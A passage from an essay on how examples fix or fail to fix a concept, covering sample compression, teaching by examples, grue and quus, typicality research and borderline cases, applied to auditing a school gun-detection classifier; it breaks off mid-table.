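Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every learnable class of concepts has a compression scheme of limited size. The answer involves the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures a class's flexibility by the size of the largest set of objects that its concepts can label in every possible way. Single ranges have VC dimension 2, because they can match any labeling of two scores but cannot accept two outer scores while rejecting one between them. The class of all 65,536 concepts on 16 objects has VC dimension 16.

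Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a class of VC dimension d needs a number of stored examples at most proportional to d. Until November 2026, the best bound for general classes that depended only on d was exponential in d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues then proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) that a number of examples proportional to d² log² d is enough, along with a small number of extra bits. An AI system at Google running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof on its own for about $344. The conjecture is still open.

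In this construction, the stored examples may reveal little to someone who looks at them. The compressor and the reconstructor use the same arbitrary order of all the concepts in the class, fixed before any data are seen. Most of the stored examples serve only to divide the concepts into groups that label those examples alike. The first concept in each group, in that order, gets a vote. The remaining examples set the weights of the votes, and the final classifier is the weighted majority.

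With a different order, other concepts could get the votes, and the same stored examples could produce a different classifier. An inspector could confirm that every stored example has the right label and still not know how the classifier would label a new case. Goldman and Kearns exclude codes agreed between teacher and learner from their definition of teaching, because a few examples could then merely spell out the concept's name. Compression allows such codes, so it shows that a few examples can determine a concept, but not that a person could tell from those examples what the concept is.

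### How the examples were chosen

How someone chose the examples can also be evidence about the concept. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares three ways of choosing them.

In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random from everything available and then says whether the concept applies to it. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from only the objects to which the concept applies. Shafto and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has the concept "cat" in mind. The speaker might point to a desk and say it isn't a cat under weak sampling, but would point to some cat in the room under strong sampling.

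Strong sampling favors smaller concepts. If a concept h applies to |h| objects, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, and the probability of drawing n particular examples in a row is 1/|h|ⁿ. Psychologists call this preference the size principle. In the test-score example, suppose that 30 and 60 are random draws from the scores that earn a B. The range from 30 to 60 contains 31 scores, and the range from 0 to 100 contains 101. The two draws are therefore (101/31)², or about 10.6, times as probable under the smaller range. If twelve random draws all fall between 30 and 60, the factor is about 1.4 million.

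The effect on a new case can be large. Suppose the student considers all ranges equally likely at first and wants to know whether 70 earns a B:

| What the student knows | Probability that 70 earns a B |
|---|---|
| 30 and 60 earn a B (weak sampling) | 76 percent |
| 30 and 60 are random draws from the B scores (strong sampling) | 61 percent |
| Twelve random draws from the B scores have 30 as the lowest and 60 as the highest | 6 percent |

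Under strong sampling, adding examples between 30 and 60 makes 70 less likely to belong, but in a standard exemplar model, another stored example can only increase a new item's total similarity to the category. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) note in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that leading models of categorization and generalization make qualitatively different predictions, even though the two tasks are closely related.

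A teacher does better than random sampling by choosing examples for their effect on the learner. In the model that Shafto and colleagues propose, the teacher is more likely to choose examples d for a concept h the more strongly those examples would lead the learner to believe h:

P(teacher chooses d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger α means a more selective teacher. The learner knows this and infers which concept would have led a helpful teacher to choose the given examples. A perfectly selective teacher who may give only two positive examples of the range from 30 to 60 will choose 30 and 60. A learner who knows how the teacher chooses can infer the exact range from those two examples, without any negative ones.

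People seem to reason in this way from a very early age, and it can mislead them. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which 10-month-old infants watched an adult repeatedly hide a toy under one container, then hide it under a second. Infants often kept searching under the first container, but significantly less if the adult had not called their names and made eye contact during the earlier trials. One explanation is that the infants took the adult's behavior as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

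### Whether a network chooses examples as a teacher would

An auditor who sees twelve handguns and no toys may similarly infer that the detector rejects toy guns. The absence of toys would support that inference if a good teacher had chosen the images to explain the detector's concept, and would support it less strongly if the images were random draws from the acceptance set. Neither assumption holds for the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues. Training positions its prototypes to help with classification, so they are not random draws, and nothing in that training represents what a person would infer from them. A good teacher of the range from 30 to 60 would show scores at its edges and just beyond them, but this training gives no particular reason to expect prototypes at the edges of the concept, or paired with examples it rejects.

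Someone else can teach by selecting examples with a human learner in mind. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried this with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Participants saw a picture and guessed which of two labels the classifier had given it. One group of 76 people saw only the picture and the two labels. Another group of 66 also saw two training images from each category, selected with a computer model of a human learner, and maps of the areas that most influenced the classifier.

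Without the examples and maps, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. They predicted its answer correctly in 85 percent of the cases where it was right but in only 33 percent of those where it was wrong. With the examples and maps, these figures were 79 and 44 percent. The overall accuracy of their predictions rose from 49.8 to 55.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

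The improvement was real but small, and the maps may account for some of it. It also depended on the mix of pictures, and the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of those in the experiment. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right more than about 64 percent of the time, people who received the help would predict its answers less accurately overall than people who did not. The help would still be useful to an auditor, who mainly wants to find mistakes. But even with examples chosen to teach, people still missed more than half of the classifier's errors. The finding that people project their own judgments onto a classifier is also a reason to doubt any inspector who thinks a concept is obvious from the images.

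### Grue

In each of these cases someone has specified the candidate concepts, such as ranges or boxes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that examples cannot justify that choice. His argument uses an invented color word, "grue", defined in terms of some future time t. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No object has to change color to be grue.

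1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. By definition, every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. So the same examples fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
4. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that people will first examine after t.
5. If fit with the examples were all that mattered, the examples would support both predictions equally.
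6. But people are right to expect green emeralds, so something other than fit with the examples must matter.

Goodman argued that whether a word has a date built into it depends on the language one starts with. He was replying to the natural objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He defined a second word, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t", so for that speaker "green" would be the word with a date in it.

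Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it much more often in past predictions. This restricts the candidates to concepts with a history of such use. His answer describes a sensible habit, but it may not explain why the habit should succeed.

The auditor's twelve images also fit grue-like alternatives to "handgun", such as a concept that covers handguns in pictures from the cameras used in training and cordless drills in pictures from any other camera. Nobody would suggest this as the meaning of "handgun", but a classifier could behave differently on pictures from unfamiliar cameras, and pictures from the training cameras cannot rule that out.

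### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) draws a more troubling conclusion from a similar example. Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and must now work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, which would make 5 the right answer.

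1. The person has worked out only finitely many sums, all with numbers below 57.
2. All the answers fit both plus and quus.
3. If the person meant plus, some fact about the person must make that so, and it must explain why 125 is the answer they *ought* to give.
4. Instructions in the person's mind, such as "count both heaps together", cannot be that fact, because the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus".
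5. The person's dispositions cannot be that fact either. They are finite, they include a tendency to make mistakes, and they concern what the person would answer, not what the person should answer.
6. So, unless there is some other candidate, no fact makes it true that the person meant plus.

Goodman questions which hypothesis the evidence supports, so his argument casts doubt on whether examples can certify a concept. Kripke questions whether there is any fact about meaning for the evidence to support, which casts doubt on whether examples can even fix a concept. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact and instead describes how people talk about meaning. They count someone as meaning plus if that person's answers agree with the community's often enough.

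Many philosophers reject step 5. They argue that a theory could separate mistakes from correct answers by picking out the dispositions that matter, such as those a person has under good conditions. But it is hard to say which conditions are good without already assuming what the person means.

The argument is weaker against claims about a classifier's acceptance set than against claims about the intended category, because the acceptance set doesn't depend on any fact about what the classifier should accept. Suppose the school district and its auditor have always agreed about which pictures show handguns but have never considered a working pistol built into a phone case. Their past agreement doesn't settle whether it counts as a handgun. They can write a definition, but someone may later have to decide how its words apply to another unexpected object.

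### Three ways to cut down the candidates

One way to exclude grue and quus is to appeal to natural kinds. On this view, the world contains divisions, such as those between chemical elements, and concepts that follow them are better candidates than concepts that don't. The philosopher David Lewis applied this idea to Kripke's problem in 1983, arguing that plus is a more natural meaning than quus. This shrinks the version space to concepts that match real divisions, whether or not anyone knows where those divisions are. It works best for categories like gold. It works less well for handguns, a category people made for their own purposes, because no natural boundary separates a starting pistol from a firearm. Even where natural divisions exist, a classifier may have learned something else that happened to work on its training pictures.

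Another way is to choose the simplest concept that fits the examples. In the test-score example, only one of the 1,651 candidates has the fewest separate ranges. This rule needs a measure of simplicity, and the length of a description depends on the language, as Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" illustrate. Within a fixed language, simplicity gives a definite ranking. For a neural network, the architecture and training take the place of the language, and a concept that is simple in those terms may be very complicated to describe in English.

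W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) argues that people are born treating some things as more alike than others, because otherwise nobody could learn a word from a few examples. People's standards of similarity are alike enough for a child to apply "yellow" much as its parents do, and natural selection may explain why these standards often lead to correct predictions. These shared standards restrict the candidates to concepts whose members are similar by human standards, which would exclude grue.

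Of the three proposals, Quine's best explains why an auditor looking at twelve pictures of handguns is confident. The auditor and the firearms instructor would probably agree about a thirteenth picture because they have similar senses of what resembles what. But this sense of similarity limits which concepts people are likely to form, and a network need not share it.

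## What typicality says about membership

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. People agree about typicality as well as about similarity. The auditor and the firearms instructor would probably both choose a black pistol seen from the side as a better picture of a handgun than a pink one half hidden in someone's palm. If all twelve stored pictures show highly typical handguns, they may seem to satisfy premise 4 of the argument for certification, that the examples cover the kinds of case that matter. Whether they do depends on whether a concept's best examples show what the concept covers.

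### Typicality and family resemblance

The standard typicality ratings come from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). For each category, people rated 50 to 60 items on how well each one fit their idea or image of what the category name means. Among 20 weapons that Rosch later chose from these ratings, the gun ranked first, followed by the knife and the sword. The last three were words, feet and screwdrivers.

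Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain why some members of a category seem to be better examples of it than others. They started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word applies to may be alike as relatives are, with many overlapping features but none that all of them share. For example, four objects might have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each shares a feature with the next, but AB and DE share none.

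To measure this, Rosch and Mervis gave each feature a weight equal to the number of category members that have it, and then added up the weights of each member's features:

F(i) = Σₐ nₐ

Here a runs over the features of item i, and nₐ is the number of members with feature a. In the example, B, C and D each have a weight of 2, and A and E each have a weight of 1, so BC and CD score 4, and AB and DE score 3.

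Rosch and Mervis applied the measure to 20 members of each of six categories. They had 400 students list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item. Members with higher family resemblance scores were also the ones that people had rated more typical:

| Category | Rank correlation between family resemblance and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical members | Attributes common to the five least typical members |
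|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Pictures of everyday objects gave similar results, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Typical members also overlapped less with other categories. These findings are correlational, but Rosch and Mervis found the same pattern in artificial categories of letter strings, where they could control the overlap.

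The last two columns of the table matter most to an inspector. The five most typical weapons (gun, knife, sword, bomb and hand grenade) share nine attributes, while the five least typical (poison, scissors, words, foot and screwdriver) share none. Someone who saw only the first five could easily mistake the nine shared attributes for a definition of "weapon".

People seem to make this mistake about their own concepts. In Rosch and Mervis's study, no category had more than one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and in three categories that attribute, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many other things. Yet when Rosch and Mervis described the results, participants and audiences usually insisted that the members shared many attributes, even when they could think of counterexamples to every one they named. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when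 they hear a category's name, and those examples do share many attributes.

### Better and worse odd numbers

If typicality were a degree of membership, a robin would be more of a bird than a penguin is, and a category whose members all belong equally would have no best examples.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, asked people about categories that have exact definitions, such as odd numbers. People said that a number is either odd or not, but they still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, with 3 ahead of 447. Both numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, which is all that being odd requires.

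So typicality ratings can't show whether membership in a category has degrees. They also can't show what the membership rule is, since good examples of odd numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7, are also all prime and less than ten.

Other concepts work the same way. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) gives the example of a grandmother. A typical one has white hair and bakes cookies, but a woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, whatever her hair color. Typicality can also change while membership stays the same. Caplan and Barr point out that a penguin might be a poor example of a bird in Montreal but a good one in the Antarctic, although it is clearly a bird in both places.

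### Ideals, goals and familiarity

Typicality has sources other than family resemblance. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people make up for a particular purpose, such as things to take from one's home during a fire. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket all belong, but they share hardly any features apart from being worth saving. Barsalou still found typicality differences as marked as those in ordinary categories.

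In a 1985 study, Barsalou compared three possible sources of typicality: an item's similarity to the category's average member, its closeness to an ideal, and how often people had met it as a member of the category. All three helped predict typicality, but similarity to the average helped little for goal-based categories. For example, the ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, although the average diet food has some.

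An auditor who sees a highly typical example therefore doesn't know why it is typical. It could be near the category's average, or it could be an extreme case that serves the category's purpose unusually well. The second possibility matters for the gun detector if the intended category is "scenes that a person should check", which is based on a goal. A man aiming a rifle down a school corridor would be an excellent example of such a scene, but the auditor would learn very little from it about whether the category includes a holstered pistol, a replica or a student reaching into a coat.

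### How much a category varies

A central example also doesn't show how far the category extends. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, people imagined a round object with a diameter halfway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. One group decided whether the object was a quarter or a pizza, another which it was more similar to, and a third which it was more typical of.

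Hampton reports that Rips used several such pairs, each with one category that varies little, like quarters, and one that varies a lot, like pizzas. Overall, 69 percent of similarity judgments favored the category that varies little, but 63 percent of membership judgments favored the one that varies a lot. Typicality judgments were nearly even, with 54 percent favoring the category that varies little. People apparently reasoned that a pizza could be that small but a quarter could not be that large.

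The reasoning is sound, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a bakery sells equal numbers of machine-made and handmade cookies. The machine-made ones average 6 centimeters across with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the handmade ones average 10 centimeters with a standard deviation of 2. (The standard deviation measures how widely sizes spread around the average.) If both kinds follow a bell curve, the relative probability of a cookie of size x is

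p(x) ∝ (1/σ) · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. A cookie 7.5 centimeters across is closer to the average machine-made cookie, by 1.5 centimeters to 2.5. But the formula gives about 0.022 for machine-made and 0.229 for handmade, so the cookie is about ten times as likely to be handmade.

The best boundary is at about 7.1 centimeters, but someone who had seen only one perfectly typical cookie of each kind would probably put it halfway between them, at 8 centimeters. They also couldn't tell from those two cookies that there is a second boundary at about 4.4 centimeters, below which a cookie is again more likely to be handmade because the machine almost never makes one that small.

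Sometimes the most central member is even an unlikely one. Rips and Allan Collins showed people graphs of how often different values occurred in a group. In a group of fifth graders and their fathers, for example, most heights would be near the average child's or the average father's, with few in between. People rated a person of in-between height as more typical of such a group, but thought someone of a common child's or father's height was more likely to belong to it.

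Hampton has two objections to the pizza result. First, Edward Smith and Steven Sloman found in 1994 that people's judgments of similarity and membership differed only when they thought aloud while deciding. Second, a similarity theory can explain the result by giving each category its own cutoff, so that an object must be much more like a typical quarter to count as a quarter than like a typical pizza to count as a pizza. People could learn these cutoffs from the examples they meet.

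The second objection defends similarity theories well, but it doesn't help an inspector. It uses the cutoff to capture how much a category varies, and a typical example doesn't show the cutoff either.

### Hampton's defense of typicality

Rips used unusual cases, and Hampton wanted to know how often typicality and membership diverge in ordinary ones. If people categorize by similarity to a prototype, a more typical item should never be less likely to count as a member than a less typical one. Hampton tested this on older data in which one group had rated how typical items were of a category and another had judged, yes or no, whether each item belonged to it. The analysis covered 482 items in 17 categories.

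Typicality accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in how often people accepted an item as a member, after an adjustment for differences in how they had used the scale across categories. Obvious non-members, such as a car in the list of animals, made membership easier to predict, so Hampton repeated the test on the 324 items that between 5 and 95 percent of people had accepted. The correlation between predicted and actual acceptance was still 0.85.

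In Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization*, a shorter defense of the same view, typicality predicted membership judgments best for sport and worst for fish. For sport, the proportion of people who accepted an item as a member rose smoothly with its typicality, but for fish, items with nearly the same typicality, between 5 and 6 on the scale, had acceptance rates anywhere from 20 to 90 percent.

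Hampton found 36 items that people accepted as category members clearly more or less often than typicality predicted. They accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They also accepted orange juice as a fruit less often than predicted, presumably because it is closely associated with fruit without being one. They accepted some unfamiliar items, such as the lamprey, more often than predicted, perhaps because people hesitate to call something typical when they barely know it.

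Hampton then had 20 students judge the items again to test these explanations. Three factors helped explain the discrepancies: whether an item was unfamiliar, whether it was a part or product of a category member, and whether it did or didn't belong "technically speaking." The technical judgments mattered for animals but not for artifacts such as furniture and vehicles. People were less likely to accept an artifact as a member if it fit better in another category, as a hammer fits better among tools than weapons.

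Hampton came up with the explanations after seeing which items didn't fit the pattern, so they are weaker evidence than advance predictions would have been. Still, the main result is convincing. For many everyday categories, people's typicality ratings are a good guide to which items they will accept as members.

Hampton also suggests why the two judgments can differ. When people rate typicality, they usually assume the item belongs, so they attend to features that vary among members, such as the brown or black color of typical horses. To decide whether something is a horse, they need features that separate horses from other things, such as having a horse for a mother. Hampton calls this account speculative. If it is right, an example's typicality may depend on features that have little to do with its membership.

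### What a best example implies

Suppose typicality predicts membership perfectly, so that an item belongs to the category exactly when its typicality is above some cutoff. If an inspector learns that an item rated 9.8 out of 10 for typicality is a member, this shows only that items rated 9.8 or higher are members, which is hardly any of the category. If the item is instead rated 5.2, everything rated 5.2 or higher must be a member. Learning that an item rated 5.1 is not a member would then leave only items rated between 5.1 and 5.2 undecided.

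The most typical members are therefore the least informative about what a concept covers, even when typicality works exactly as Hampton's theory predicts. Mid-range scores were uninformative in the same way in the test-score example. An auditor cannot learn from twelve excellent pictures of handguns how poor an example the detector would still accept.

The evidence also suggests that typicality is a fair guide to the ranking of members when a concept, such as sport or furniture, has no explicit definition, its usual features tend to occur together, and people know its members well. Typicality is a worse guide where experts apply a technical test, as with fish, and no guide where a definition settles membership, as with odd numbers. For categories based on goals, it depends on knowing the goal.

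"Handgun" probably belongs mostly to the first group. The auditor can reasonably expect people to agree about ordinary pistols and disagree more about strange ones. But if a school district adopts a legal definition of "firearm", the label becomes more like "odd number", because a strange-looking object that meets the definition counts as a firearm just as fully as a police pistol does.

### Typicality in language models

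All of this concerns human judgments, so an auditor who wanted to use typicality to predict what a classifier accepts would also have to know whether the classifier ranks examples as people do. Researchers have studied this question mostly in language models, which learn to predict text.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 such models with the classic ratings by Rosch and others, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers grouped the words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words, and checked how well the groups matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers.

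They then measured how close each word's embedding was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with human typicality ratings. Most of the rank correlations were below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. Layers that were best at separating the categories were generally worse at matching typicality. These models could sort words into roughly the right categories, but their rankings of the members within a category didn't closely match people's.

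Shani and colleagues conclude that language models miss much of the fine structure of human concepts. This conclusion may be too strong, because it depends on how they measured typicality. The embedding of "bird" reflects how writers use the word, and it need not lie at the center of the embeddings for robins, sparrows and penguins. The study also needed access to embeddings, which excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so its results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

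Studies of what models predict have found more agreement with people than studies of their embeddings. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, measured the probabilities that models assign to sentences such as "football is a sport". These probabilities correlated positively but modestly with human typicality ratings. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports significant correlations in nearly all of Rosch's categories.

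The agreement also depends on the category. Using Italian words, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models treat a tumbler as a more natural example of a glass than a shot glass is. The models did worse on categories for which people could name many kinds, perhaps because no single kind stands out as the obvious example.

These results are compatible. A model could have learned from text that robins are typical birds without placing "robin" especially close to "bird" in its internal space. A classifier that sorts by distance to stored examples relies on its internal distances. The language studies cannot show how an image classifier arranges handguns, but they give a reason not to assume that its arrangement matches the auditor's.

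### Typical and unusual images

Research on vision models suggests a further problem with typical examples. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) compared how different vision models represent the same photographs. The representations were most similar across models for clear, standard images of a category and least similar for cluttered, ambiguous or unusual ones, and this similarity correlated strongly with how prototypical an image was.

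If gun detectors follow the same pattern, pictures of typical handguns are poor tests for telling a good detector from a bad one. Two detectors might represent all twelve of the auditor's pictures similarly and still treat a partly hidden pistol quite differently. This is only a plausible inference, because the study compared internal representations, not final labels, but it fits the earlier point that members near the cutoff reveal more than members near the center.

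An auditor might hope to avoid human bias by having a program check whether each picture matches its label. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) examines programs that score how well an image fits a written description, and describes a way in which they can go wrong. The test pairs a correct but less typical image with a typical image that contradicts the description. It counts a failure when

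M(T, I_adv) ≥ M(T, I_corr)

where M is the program's score, T the description, I_adv the typical but wrong image and I_corr the correct one. Given the description "a car with three wheels", for example, a program with this bias might score an ordinary four-wheeled car at least as high as a real three-wheeler. A program like that could approve the most typical pictures for the wrong reason, and reject unusual ones that the auditor most needs to see.

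### Why easy examples can mislead

There is still a serious case for showing people typical examples. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that designers should use prototypes more often to explain programs that work on tables of data, such as loan applications. Citing Rosch's work, they say people classify things by comparing them with a central mental example. They conclude that a prototype is easier to understand than a list of feature weights, and that it lets people without technical training quickly notice when a model's reasoning looks wrong.

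The claim about ease is plausible. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a study in which, for images, text and audio, people preferred explanations by example to explanations by feature weights and understood them better. But they acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven" in applied, high-stress settings.

Rosch's findings are not enough to support the argument. Rosch and Mervis measured which members of a category people consider typical and what those members have in common. They wrote that their research was not meant to provide a model of how people learn categories or form prototypes. Researchers still dispute whether people classify things by comparing them with a central example, as the experiments on exemplar and prototype models show.

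Even if Rosch's work established that people think in prototypes, it would show only that prototypes are easy to understand, not that a person who understands a model's prototypes knows what the model accepts. Karolczak and Stefanowski in effect concede this when they assign the exploration of a model's decision boundary to counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's decision. They recommend using prototypes together with such methods and warn that prototypes alone could oversimplify a complicated boundary.

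They also suggest that prototypes can make people more careful, because a prototype that clashes with a person's own idea of the category prompts a closer look. This could work well when a stored example is visibly wrong, such as a "handgun" prototype that shows only a hand. But twelve prototypes showing typical handguns would not prompt a closer look, even if the detector also accepted bags of chips.

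## Borderline cases and near misses

A starting pistol, a flare gun, or a replica that fires plastic pellets may be a borderline handgun. People's answers about such objects are unstable, so the auditor has no settled standard to check the detector against. A bag of chips is not a borderline case, because nobody who sees one clearly doubts whether it is a handgun.

### Disagreement and changes of mind

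McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 Princeton students answer 540 yes-or-no questions about whether an item belongs to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The 18 categories included fruit, fish, furniture, diseases, ships and weather phenomena. About a month later, the same students answered all the questions again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

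The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated things, such as cucumbers. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that 17 percent of all answers went against the majority and 12 percent changed after a month. These averages include the easy questions, so the rates for difficult ones were higher.

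Hampton notes that the items that divided the group were largely the same ones on which individual students changed their minds. This suggests that the disagreement was not simply between students with firm but different opinions.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. Their data fit that conclusion, but the answers would look much the same if each student had a sharp cutoff that moved a little from day to day.

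The instability of category judgments is well established. Verheyen and colleagues tested 60 Belgian students twice on 132 items, most of them borderline. For all but eight items, at least one student changed their answer. Those eight were clear members of their categories, including goldfish, tennis and hammers.

### Cups, bowls and context

In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked what they would call them. As the vessels got wider relative to their depth, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl". People were also more likely to say "bowl" if they imagined food in the vessel.

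Labov turned the answers into a definition of "cup", which Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout, reproduces. Let r be the amount by which a vessel's ratio of width to depth differs from 1. Up to a value r_b, people always say "cup", and from r_t on they never do. In between,

P(cup) = (r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b)

The value of r_b is the sum of contributions from the features the vessel has, such as a handle, a saucer or use for hot liquids.

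Suppose, for illustration, that r_b is 0.3 and r_t is 0.9. A vessel 1.6 times as wide as it is deep has an r of 0.6, so half of the answers should be "cup". If a handle adds 0.2 to r_b and leaves r_t unchanged, the share of "cup" answers rises to 75 percent, although the vessel's proportions are the same.

Labov's result might suggest that categories seem vague only because experiments leave out context. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) tested this idea with eight categories in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*. One group of students read that their answers would serve a technical purpose, such as tax rules or environmental monitoring. A second group read about a practical purpose, such as a department store's stock database, and a third was given no purpose.

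The stories made almost no difference. With a technical purpose, 18.0 percent of answers were in the minority, compared with 17.1 percent with a practical purpose and 18.6 percent with none. The department store was a partial exception, reducing disagreement about tools from 21 to 17 percent, probably because students could picture where the store would keep things. In a second experiment, students explained the story aloud before they answered, and those with the technical purpose disagreed more than those with the practical one (21 versus 17 percent).

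Labov changed how people imagined using the object, while most of these stories changed only the reason for sorting. A school district therefore shouldn't expect reviewers to agree about starting pistols just because they know the answers have legal consequences.

### Why a case is borderline

People can hesitate over a picture because they lack a fact. A grainy frame may show either a pistol or a phone, and a sharper image would show which. People can also have all the facts and still hesitate because the concept is vague, as they might over a starting pistol in plain view. Two people may also each be confident and disagree because they have different concepts. For one reviewer a handgun has to fire bullets, and for another it only has to look as if it could.

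*The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) suggests that missing facts and vague concepts affect people's judgments differently. Thirty-two students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half could answer only true or false, and the other half could also say they were not completely sure. For general knowledge, the extra option raised the consistency of definite answers from 82 to 90 percent. For statements about categories, it made no difference (82 versus 81 percent).

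People seem to know which facts they don't know, and they say so both times they are asked. With a vague concept, deciding whether an olive is *clearly* a fruit is apparently as hard as deciding whether it is a fruit. The groups were small, and the extra option didn't help with statements about the students' own lives either, so this is not a clean test for vagueness. The results still suggest that an "unsure" button would make labels more consistent for blurred pictures but do little for strange objects.

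Different concepts leave another sort of trace. If people share a concept and differ only in how strict they are, they should all rank the candidates in the same order. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, looked for groups with different orders in the answers of 250 students. Their model gives the probability of a yes as an S-shaped function, which can be written

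P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β − θ)))

where β is how well the item meets the group's criteria, θ is how strict the person is, and α sets how steeply the probability rises.

One order of items was enough for fruit, vegetables and furniture, but the other five categories needed two or three. The students split almost evenly over sports, apparently because some cared about physical effort and others about rules and competition. Hiking had a β of −1.25 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, while darts had 0.38 and −0.95. With θ at 0 and α at 1, a person in the first group has a 59 percent chance of accepting darts as a sport, compared with 28 percent in the second. The chances for hiking are 22 and 61 percent. The two orders were otherwise very similar, with a correlation of 0.91, so the groups could talk about sports at length without noticing the difference.

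One person can also switch between such concepts. In the study by Verheyen and colleagues, 73 percent of the students fell into a different group a month later for at least one of six categories. The figure would probably be lower for categories in general, because the researchers chose ones already known to divide people.

### What a sharp classifier could match

The best-known puzzle about vagueness is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains one at a time leaves no heap. A classifier with a cutoff avoids the puzzle by imposing a sharp boundary. If it raises an alert at every score of 0.80 or more, it will flag a picture that scores 0.80 but not an almost identical one that scores 0.79.

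Most philosophers would say that the concept of a handgun has no sharp boundary, so no sharp acceptance set can match it exactly. Timothy Williamson and some others think that vague words do have sharp boundaries, but that nobody can know where they are. On their view, a classifier could match the concept exactly, but nobody could certify that it did. Either way, an auditor needs a standard of matching that people can check.

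The least demanding standard is agreement on clear cases. The classifier must accept whatever nearly everyone accepts and reject whatever nearly everyone rejects, but it may draw its line anywhere in between. This is a reasonable minimum, and a detector that flags chip bags fails it. However, very different classifiers can meet this standard, and people may not agree on which cases are clear.

A more ambitious standard is to match the spread of human answers. If 44 percent of people call darts a sport, the classifier should give darts a score of 0.44. This score keeps information that a yes-or-no label loses, but it doesn't show why people differ. In the numbers above, 44 percent is roughly the combined figure for the two groups of students, and it doesn't match either group. The score alone also isn't enough to determine whether to send an officer, and adding a cutoff for alerts brings back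 the sharp boundary.

The remaining option is for someone with authority to make a ruling. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted criteria for planets that excluded Pluto, because it had not cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Astronomers chose this boundary because they needed one, not because they had discovered that Pluto was never a planet in the ordinary sense. A school district could likewise rule that starting pistols and realistic replicas count, since an officer would have to respond to them anyway. Words such as "realistic" will still leave some borderline cases, but fewer.

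Of these standards, only a ruling makes a gun detector's answers in the disputed region right or wrong, so an error rate that covers this region requires a ruling. Agreement on clear cases should constrain the ruling. The spread of human answers is probably most useful before the ruling, because it shows which objects need one.

### Two classifiers with the same best examples

Suppose an artist draws 100 pictures in which a pistol gradually turns into a cordless drill. Two classifiers both measure how far a picture is from the pistol, and they differ only in their cutoffs:

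| Pictures | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | handgun | handgun |
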